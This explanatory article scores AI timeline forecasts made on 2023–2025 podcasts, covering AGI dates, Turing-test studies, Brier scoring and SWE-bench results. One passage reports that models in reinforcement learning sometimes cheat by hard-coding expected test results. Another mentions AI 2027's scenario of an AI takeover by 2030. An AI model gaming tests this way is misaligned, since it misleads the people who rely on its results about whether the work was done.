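# How AI timeline predictions made on podcasts in 2023–2025 turned out

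## Who made predictions on podcasts, and what did they predict?

In long podcast interviews between 2023 and 2025, many AI developers and some skeptics predicted what AI would achieve and by when. Their predictions ranged from a model's score on a single programming test to the year that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do) would arrive. Many of the deadlines have passed, so those predictions can be compared with what happened.

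### Why long interviews

Long podcast interviews recorded some of the reasoning behind experts' predictions, which surveys mostly leave out. They also reached people who rarely spoke in public, such as the researcher Carl Shulman, an adviser to one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Shulman had appeared on only one podcast before *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced him by saying he had decided to go "directly to the source".

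A host with three or four hours can also press a guest for a specific answer. In the October 2023 episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel asked Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, when an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy output), and invited him to give probabilities. Patel then cited a faster estimate that another guest had given on the show and asked why Christiano's was slower.

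The numbers given in such exchanges are often rough. Christiano called his "pretty made up" and said they were six to nine months old. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted that people would quote the years he gave without the caveats. He said this in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, before giving Fridman a date.

Five shows matter most. The Dwarkesh Podcast hosted most of the interviews. Lex Fridman's show and the Joe Rogan Experience reach much broader audiences. The 80,000 Hours Podcast belongs to a non-profit that gives career advice and has a strong interest in AI risk. Epoch After Hours belongs to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

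### The interviews and their dates

Amodei's first estimate was narrower than its later reputation suggests. In August 2023, he told Patel in the episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that in two or three years a model might seem like "a generally well educated human" in a conversation of an hour or so. He added that it might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

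Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, told Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Dwarkesh Podcast released the conversation, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, on 26 October 2023. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would first have the machine pass a very broad set of tasks, then have people search for something ordinary that it could not do. If they found nothing, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived.

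That same month, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. That is a higher bar than AGI, although he thought getting there from AGI might take a couple of years at most.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, spoke to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 15 May 2024. Patel asked him to imagine AGI arriving the next year. Schulman did not expect that, and said it "could be two or three years instead". The episode's title presented this as a "plan for 2027 AGI". *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, a written commentary, gives a firmer figure. It puts his median for an AI doing his own job at five years, meaning he thought this was as likely as not to happen by 2029.

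Three weeks later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI and was starting an investment firm built around AGI, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) reproduces Patel's summary of the argument, which ends in "2027 AGI". In the essay series he published that month, Aschenbrenner asked readers to take 2027 seriously as a date for AGI but gave no probability for it.

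Amodei discussed timelines again with Fridman in November 2024. He preferred the term "powerful AI", which the two described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He said that simply extrapolating recent trends would put its arrival in 2026 or 2027, but he did not fully believe the extrapolation and thought a mild delay was most likely.

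In April 2025 Patel interviewed guests with short and long timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander presented their scenario AI 2027 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. 80,000 Hours, in an interview with Kokotajlo, described the scenario as a path to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on 17 April in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel asked when AI could replace a remote worker in everything that can be done remotely. One guest said around 2045 and the other about five years sooner, both less than the 30 years in the episode's title.

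Erdil did say thirty years elsewhere, on Epoch After Hours. When he and Barnett compared timelines there around May 2025, he predicted that AI able to do any remote job was about thirty years away. Both April figures, one of which was his, were at least ten years earlier than this, though they were for nearly the same event and given at nearly the same time. Differences of a few years between speakers, or between one speaker's successive interviews, therefore deserve some caution.

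| Month | Show | Speaker and post at the time | Main estimate or subject | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Dwarkesh | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | Seems like an educated person in an hour's talk: two or three years | Fits badly |
| Oct 2023 | Dwarkesh | Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | AGI: 50% by 2028 | Short |
| Oct 2023 | Dwarkesh | Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center | Dyson-sphere AI: 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Fits badly |
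| Mar 2024 | Dwarkesh | Sholto Douglas, Google DeepMind; Trenton Bricken, Anthropic | Reliability of agents | Unsorted |
| May 2024 | Dwarkesh | John Schulman, co-founder, OpenAI | AI does his job: median five years | Fits badly |
| Jun 2024 | Dwarkesh | Leopold Aschenbrenner, investor, formerly OpenAI | AGI: 2027 | Short |
| Jun 2024 | Dwarkesh | François Chollet, researcher, Google | Doubt that language models alone lead to AGI | Unsorted |
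| Nov 2024 | Lex Fridman | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | "Powerful AI": 2026 or 2027, with a mild delay likely | Short |
| Jan 2025 | Joe Rogan | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, Meta | AI-written code | Unsorted |
| Apr 2025 | Dwarkesh | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Scott Alexander, blogger | AGI: 2027, in a scenario | Short |
| Apr 2025 | Dwarkesh | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders, Mechanize | All remote work: about 2045, and about five years sooner | Long |
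| Apr 2025 | Dwarkesh | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, Meta | AI-written code | Unsorted |
| Spring 2025 | Epoch After Hours | Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | Any remote job: about 30 years (Erdil). Capabilities for very fast growth: 10 to 15 years (Barnett) | Long |
| May 2025 | Dwarkesh | Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, Anthropic | Software agents | Unsorted |
| Oct 2025 | Dwarkesh | Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI and Tesla | AGI: about a decade | Long |

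### Sorting the speakers

A short-timeline speaker is someone whose median or best guess for AGI, at the time of the interview, was 2030 or earlier. A long-timeline speaker put it ten or more years away. Anyone else who gave a date falls in between. The long-timeline boundary moves with the interview date, so a forecast of 2034 counts as long if it was made in 2023 but falls in between if it was made in 2025.

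Legg, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Amodei (as of November 2024) had short timelines, though the classification of Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo rests on a headline year, which is weaker evidence than a stated median. Erdil and Besiroglu clearly had long timelines. Karpathy and Barnett are borderline. Barnett gave a timeline of 10 to 15 years but said it might be shorter. He probably had the shortest timelines at Epoch AI, but people at a San Francisco lab would have considered him a sceptic.

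Three entries are hard to classify by this rule. In 2023, Amodei gave a date for AI that could hold an impressive conversation, which is much less than AGI. Schulman's prediction of five years would make him a short-timeline speaker if an AI that does a leading researcher's job counts as AGI, and a commentator on his interview suspected that OpenAI staff used a weak definition of the term. Christiano's 40% by 2040 puts his median after that year, but he conceded that other numbers he had just given implied something like 60%. A straight line from 15% in 2030 to 60% in 2040 puts the median around 2038. Subtracting two years for the step from AGI to a Dyson sphere still leaves him with a long timeline, though he declined to stand behind the figures used in this calculation. Chollet, Zuckerberg, Douglas and Bricken are in neither camp and are included for their claims about benchmarks, code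 and agents.

### Why the dates lie so far apart

The argument for short timelines extrapolates from a trend. Amodei told Fridman that models had been at the level of a high-school student, then an undergraduate a year later, and were starting to reach PhD level. If the trend continues, the next steps are close. Legg arrived at his version earlier, around 2001, when he concluded that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, that this would favor algorithms able to use both, and that in the 2020s models would train on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

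Erdil and Besiroglu instead considered which abilities AI still lacked. They argued that AI had gained a few large abilities over roughly ten years, first playing complex games, then handling language, then abstract reasoning. That is about one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computing power. AI still lacked several others, including staying coherent over very long tasks and acting independently. But training compute had already grown at least a billionfold, and could perhaps grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before data centres and chip plants took up a sizeable share of world output.

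Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot, or teaching it to reason, had taken only perhaps 1% more computing power, so getting it to act independently might be as easy. His guests replied that reasoning looked easy only because of the technology built up over the previous five years or so, and that in 2015 the same problem would have seemed insurmountable. Both sides are reasoning from a handful of past breakthroughs, without a good way to tell how many are left.

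### Terms the speakers relied on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. SWE-bench, for instance, uses real software-engineering problems. Amodei told Fridman that the best score on it had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months. A high score is better evidence of ability on the benchmark's own tasks than on others. Legg pointed out in 2023 that the usual language benchmarks did not test whether a system could understand video or remember specific recent events.

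An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, with little or no human help. For example, a coding agent opens a program's files, makes a correction, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot suggests the correction. Computer use is when an agent operates ordinary software and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models succeed less often on longer tasks. A two-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person two hours, however long the model needs. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu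 that the horizon was doubling every seven months and might reach tasks of a month or a year by 2030. Starting from one hour, five years of such doubling gives about 380 hours, or a little over two months of full-time work, which is much closer to his lower figure.

Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. Erdil expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion in 2025, three times its 2024 revenue. With steady growth at that pace, its run rate in December would be nearly $20 billion, so a revenue prediction can be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

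Verifiable tasks can be checked automatically. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and a program passes or fails its tests. In his May 2025 conversation with Patel, Douglas said this clean signal had finally made reinforcement learning (training by reward) work for language models, though models sometimes cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. Messy tasks have unclear goals, slow feedback and no automatic check. Douglas thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more verifiable steps.

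Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how far success at verifiable tasks carries over to messy ones. Erdil's favourite example was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. The model could give a decent answer when asked how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for days when it played the game.

### Who gains from a forecast

Staff at AI labs have a commercial interest in short timelines, because their companies raise very large sums from investors, who are more willing to invest if they believe that AI will soon do most human work. Aschenbrenner had a fund to promote. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel introduced him as a friend and devoted a chapter of the interview to the fund. Erdil and Besiroglu also had a commercial interest, since they were founding an automation company, but they argued for 2040 or later. Patel disclosed that he had invested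 in their company, and the sponsors of their episode included Google and Scale, which sells training data to AI labs.

Some critics have reputations at stake. Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 as a general test of how well AI systems pick up new skills, and later used them to argue that language models fall short. A researcher known for such an argument loses standing by conceding it early. Kokotajlo faces the same pressure because his best-known work, AI 2027, has a year in its title. His case also shows that a forecaster's motives are weak evidence of accuracy. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about AI risk, but almost no evidence about whether 2027 was the right year.

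## How can a remark in an interview be scored?

Scoring a forecast requires comparing it with what happened, since the forecaster's motives reveal little about whether it was right. Spoken remarks are usually too vague to compare directly, because guests leave out deadlines or use phrases such as "human level" that two listeners would understand differently. A scorer should settle the deadline and the meaning of such phrases before looking at the outcome. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the reading that gives the verdict one wanted.

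### From a remark to a verdict

The scorer starts from the exact words in the transcript, because episode titles and summaries are often more definite than what the guest said. The title of Schulman's episode is an example.

Next the scorer sets the deadline. For a range such as "two or three years", the scorer uses the longer figure and counts from the month of the interview. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year or the end of it. Legg told Patel that in 2029 someone would say "Shane, you were wrong", so he meant the end.

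The threshold is usually harder to determine. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, predicted that the iPhone would not win significant market share. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, an article on a book-summary site, puts the iPhone's share at 42% of the American smartphone market but only 6% of the world market for all mobile phones. Ballmer was badly wrong if he meant American smartphones but arguably right if he meant all phones worldwide, and it is unclear from his wording which he meant.

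Hedges and conditions go on record beside the claim. If a guest says that something will happen provided that a company tries, and no company tries, the prediction lapses. The scorer then names the evidence that would decide the matter and gives one of five verdicts:

- **Met on time:** something reached the threshold by the deadline.
- **Met late:** something reached it afterwards.
- **Missed:** the deadline has passed and nothing has reached the threshold.
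- **Still open:** the deadline lies ahead.
- **Cannot be scored:** the words or the evidence do not support any of the other four.

Many scorers have no separate grade for predictions that come true late. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry whose authors grade their own forecasts, uses hit, partial and miss. In 2023 its authors predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They graded this a miss a year later, but it came true after that. They defend the strict deadline by arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. That is reasonable, but most of their misses were wrong about timing rather than direction, and a reader who sees only "miss" cannot tell which kind of error it was.

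A claim cannot be scored if it lacks a deadline or a threshold and the context does not supply one. In his 2023 interview, Amodei expected spending on the largest models to rise by "like a factor of 100 or something", but gave no date. He also said that progress was "going to happen fast", but did not define "fast". A conditional claim cannot be scored if its condition is never met, which could happen with Douglas's answer about AI doing people's taxes. Other claims cannot be scored because nobody has run the test that would decide them.

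### Amodei's well-educated human

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He then described a model that seems well educated over an hour's conversation, and said, "I think that could happen in two or three years." Counting three years from the interview puts the deadline at the end of August 2026.

He said "could" and gave no probability. Later in the interview he said there "could be" a 50-50 chance that models would help people carry out large biological attacks in two or three years. That suggests he used "could" for things he was far from certain about, although he did not apply the figure to his prediction about the educated human. He also named one main exception, which was that a company, the industry or a government might slow development for safety reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and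 GPT-5 within the period, so such a slowdown would not be a good explanation if the prediction failed.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as meeting the threshold. Amodei summed it up as a model that "kind of sounds like a reasonably generally educated human across the board", which could call for a test of conversation ("sounds like") or of many abilities ("across the board").

Patel took it to be about conversation and, in his next question, called it "a Turing Test for an educated person". In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. Judges who could not tell them apart would pick the AI as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt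 a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time when it was not.

The study appeared in a scientific journal in May 2026 with a longer test. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it involved 205 people and 15-minute conversations, and that judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it was "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. The conversations were still only a quarter as long as Amodei's hour.

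Tougher conditions can reverse the result of a Turing test. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found that an off-the-shelf model could pass a simple test but failed an enhanced one. In the simple test, a participant chatted with a single partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was human. In the enhanced test, the participant had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. The person was trying to help expose the AI, and both people earned a bonus if they succeeded.

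Rahimov and colleagues also criticised Jones and Bergen's experiment. The typical conversation had only about eight messages, and only 76% of judges correctly identified ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, which suggests that many judges were not trying very hard. They cite an experiment without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so this does not show that the later models would have failed an hour-long test, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that passes at 15 minutes would still pass after an hour.

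A more basic problem with using a Turing test here is that a machine can pass or fail for reasons other than how educated it seems. A judge may spot a machine because it answers too quickly or knows too much. In an earlier mass experiment that Rahimov and colleagues describe, the designers gave the AI slang, jokes and deliberate delays, which help a machine pass as a person without making it seem any better educated.

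The alternative is to measure abilities directly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is nearly the same standard as Amodei's. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-5 scored below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to judge claims about AGI, describes the pattern of results as jagged, with strong knowledge but serious deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories.

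The answer changes if fewer abilities are counted. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports GPT-5's scores on that framework as 90 out of 100 for general knowledge and 100 for reading and writing. An hour's conversation draws most on these abilities. Long-term memory matters less, because an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which a recent model can process at once.

The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. GPT-4 scored 100 on four of the five parts of general knowledge and 0 on culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is about 6, because that method multiplies the scores together and drops sharply when one is close to zero. A scorer who thinks an educated person may have one blind spot would use the ordinary average, while one who takes "across the board" strictly would use the geometric mean.

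Amodei's claim could also be tested on office work, but that test would be less fair. He did not extend the claim to economic impact, partly because firms take time to fit a new tool into their work, and a model could fail in an office for that reason alone.

| Reading of the remark | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for a person in a short chat | GPT-4.5 at 5 minutes and GPT-5 at 15, in Jones and Bergen's tests | Met on time |
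| Passes for a person over a full hour | The tests of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were much shorter | Cannot be scored |
| Has an educated adult's general knowledge and literacy | GPT-5 scored 90 and 100 out of 100 | Met on time, or very nearly |
| Matches an educated adult in every ability | GPT-5 fell short, especially on long-term memory | Missed at two years; at three, it depends on later models |

Amodei was mainly describing how a model would seem to someone talking to it, so the conversational readings are closer to his words, and the evidence on them leans towards "met on time". But he specified an hour, and the tests lasted only 5 and 15 minutes, so the claim cannot be scored on this evidence. Researchers could still make it possible to score by running the hour-long test on a model that was available in August 2026.

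### Scoring a probability

When a speaker gives a probability, a scorer can do better than a one-word verdict. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, described as the most common way to measure how well probability forecasts match events. For a single forecast it is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it does not happen, they score 0.49 and 0.04.

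Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*. The expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state the probability one believes.

Taken on its own, Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 will get the same score whether or not it comes true. It scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it does not. Legg anticipated this problem and imagined telling a critic in 2029, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

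One way to learn something from a forecast like this is to pool it with many other 50% forecasts and check whether about half come true. The other is to ask for probabilities at several dates, which Legg had already supplied. In a 2011 blog post that Patel read out to him, he gave his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail towards later dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counting from 2011, these figures imply a little over a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2025.

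Legg does not seem to think AGI arrived by the end of 2025. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, about two years away. He again gave a 50% chance by 2028, and although the label had changed, the threshold was close to the one he gave Patel in 2023. His 2011 forecast therefore scores about 0.18 for the end of 2025, a little better than a coin flip.

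Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports an average of about 0.039 for its best human forecasters on one set of questions, against 0.059 for the best AI system. Someone who put 80% on each of a series of events that all happened would average about the same as those humans. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in that comparison. Averages also depend heavily on the questions, so Brier scores are only a fair comparison between people who answered the same ones. Christiano's 15% for an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2030 will score about 0.02 if no such AI exists by then, which is excellent, but almost everyone else will do about as well.

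Most podcast remarks have no probability attached, so a scorer who supplies one is partly scoring their own guess. If Amodei's "could" meant 50%, his Brier score is 0.25 whether the prediction is judged right or wrong. If it meant 80%, he scores 0.04 for a hit and 0.64 for a miss.

### How earlier scorers worked

The closest model for scoring loose remarks is a study of science-fiction writers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can predict technology decades ahead, so he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to check the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right.

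Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted the predictions. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the point was already generally known, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, 4 that it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to base it on.

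| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct among difficult claims (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

The difficulty ratings separate Heinlein from the others much more sharply than hit rates alone do. Several of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would invent time travel, and only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear outcome came true.

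Arb's method has two weaknesses for podcasts. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally used the average time span from the same writer's dated predictions. That may work for a study of forecasts thirty or more years ahead, but it would be useless for a claim about next year. Arb also ignored how confident the writers were, as Karnofsky wanted, because he cared more about whether they made surprising predictions that came true than about whether they knew their own limits.

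Scorers can also disagree about the overall result. Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, judged the record of futurists to be fine. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarises a detailed reply by the writer Dan Luu, who found that record quite bad.

Jonny Spicer, who worked at the forecasting group Sage, applied Arb's scales to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo imagined each year up to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), he judged 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell over the period, from 7 of 9 predictions fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo wrongly expected excitement about chatbots to fade in 2024, but his estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run was close.

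Spicer reported an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2 for Kokotajlo, against 0.82 for Asimov. This overstates Kokotajlo's advantage, because Spicer's own yearly counts give 1.34 and Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Spicer also counted phrases as loose as "The hype is building" as predictions. The scores are decent evidence that Kokotajlo foresaw the general course of events, but they are too rough for fine comparisons with other forecasters.

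Spicer also tried to automate the work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he describes giving a newspaper article by Asimov to OpenAI's o1 model. The model's predictions matched 10 of the 14 that Arb had found, and 7 of those 10 got the same score. A smaller model, o3-mini, did worse in a later trial on Kokotajlo's essay. Its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as though that year had passed. Both models date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones may do much better. Spicer thought Brier scores were inappropriate for texts like these, so he used Arb's subjective scales.

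In January 2025, Spicer asked in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* which forecasters people wanted him to score next. One reader asked for Aschenbrenner's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and he replied that transcripts from that show were among the things he most wanted to evaluate. Jessica Taylor has also published yearly evaluations of AI predictions.

### Which remarks reach the scorer

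Careful scoring does not help much if the sample is skewed, and there are three common ways for that to happen.

Famous predictions are a poor guide to how accurate people usually are, because people remember bold claims, whether right or wrong. Ballmer's iPhone forecast is on many lists of the worst technology predictions, while thousands of duller forecasts from the same years are on none. One way to avoid this bias is to choose the speakers first, as Karnofsky did, and then score every dated claim they made. A reader of Spicer's question, in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, asked for a database with the exact wording of each statement, or at least a large random sample.

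Guests can raise their hit rate by making easy predictions. Legg told Patel in October 2023 that the next landmark would be models that handle images and video as well as text. He was right, but Patel pointed out that ChatGPT had just gained such a feature. A guest who makes ten predictions like that will have a better hit rate than one who names a year for AGI, but will have told listeners much less. The State of AI Report, which counts 33 hits in its 69 forecasts, says it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Difficulty ratings help, but the scorer assigns them after the event, when a correct prediction may look more obvious than it was.

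Finally, hosts choose the questions. Amodei gave a date for an educated-sounding model because Patel asked about human-level AI, after Amodei had warned that such things were "really hard to know". Podcasts therefore contain many dates for AGI and far fewer for topics that guests understand better but hosts find less exciting. Hosts can also make a claim firmer later in the conversation. About four minutes after Amodei's remark, Patel dropped the "could" and asked what the world would look like "after we get to this point in two to three years".

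## Did benchmark scores arrive when speakers said they would?

Most of the benchmark results that podcast guests discussed have arrived, though not always when the guests expected. Amodei predicted a score of 90% on a programming test, which came about five months later than he expected. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on his puzzles within a year, but a model did so in six months. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer at OpenAI, expected AI to overtake people at competitive programming during 2025, and by most interpretations it did.

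| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Nov 2024 | "Probably" 90% on SWE-bench | Nov 2025 | 93.9% in April 2026 | Met late |
| Chollet, Jun 2024 | Doubts that a language model will reach 80% on ARC | Jun 2025 | 87.5% in December 2024 | Missed, if o3 counts as a language model |
| Chollet, Jun 2024 | A second version of ARC | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | Met late |
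| Mike Knoop, Jun 2024 | Nobody wins the main ARC prize in 2024 | Dec 2024 | Nobody won it | Met on time |
| Friends of Patel, Jun 2024 | Language models learn to reason by trial and reward | About Jun 2026 | September 2024 | Met on time |
| Weil, Mar 2025 | AI passes people at competitive programming | Dec 2025 | First at one world final, second at another | Met on time, on most readings |

### Amodei and SWE-bench

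Amodei told Fridman on 11 November 2024 that the best SWE-bench score, then about 50%, would "probably be at 90%" in a year, perhaps sooner. About two hours later in the conversation, he guessed that it would be at least 90% in ten months. The first prediction came due on 11 November 2025, and the second about two months earlier.

Each SWE-bench problem is a bug report or change request that a programmer has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the programmer's fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if the new code passes every test, including those that failed on the old code and those that check whether the fix broke anything else.

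The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained some faulty problems. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Most AI companies then reported scores on this version, so it is the natural one to use for Amodei's forecast. His starting figure of 3% was for January 2024, before SWE-bench Verified existed, so it came either from the original test or from a later rerun on Verified. If it came from the original, part of the rise to 50% came from switching to a cleaner test.

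Amodei allowed for some slowing, describing the scores as following an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches 100%. If the scores had followed a logistic curve, the standard form of an S-curve, at the pace of January to October 2024, they would have risen from 50% to 90% in a little over six months. He allowed ten to twelve months, which was still too short.

At the November 2025 deadline, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score from a standard run, about 77%. That fits OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which put the record at 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. So neither version of the forecast came true by its deadline.

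The first published score above 90% appears to be the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark, lists Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.8%. Anthropic ran the Mythos tests itself, and R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) warned that nobody had independently verified the results. Later models' scores removed most of the doubt about whether AI could score this high. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which reports the company's own tests, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have so little room left to improve.

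Amodei's forecast was therefore met late, by almost five months for the one-year version and about seven for the ten-month version.

### What the audit does to the verdict

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its engineers had audited 138 problems (27.6% of the test) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

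The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One problem came from a fix for three faults but described only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

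These flaws affect Amodei's forecast because 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 could not be passed fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and no model could have reached 90% fairly.

Models may have already reached 90% on the sound problems by Amodei's deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 77.2% means it solved about 386 problems. If all of those were among the 418 in which the audit found no flaws, the model solved 92% of the 418. But models do pass some of the flawed problems. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. If 31 of the 386 were of that kind, the share falls to about 85%. The audit also covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so there may be more flawed ones among the other 362. The evidence is too rough to show whether the best model was above or below 90%.

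The 2026 scores, by contrast, look too high. A model that scores 97% on 500 problems fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Some models may be good at guessing what a hidden test requires, OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call a problem impossible, or the models may have already seen the answers.

OpenAI found good evidence of this last possibility. The projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. While solving another problem, GPT-5.2 produced from memory a setting in the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left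 out.

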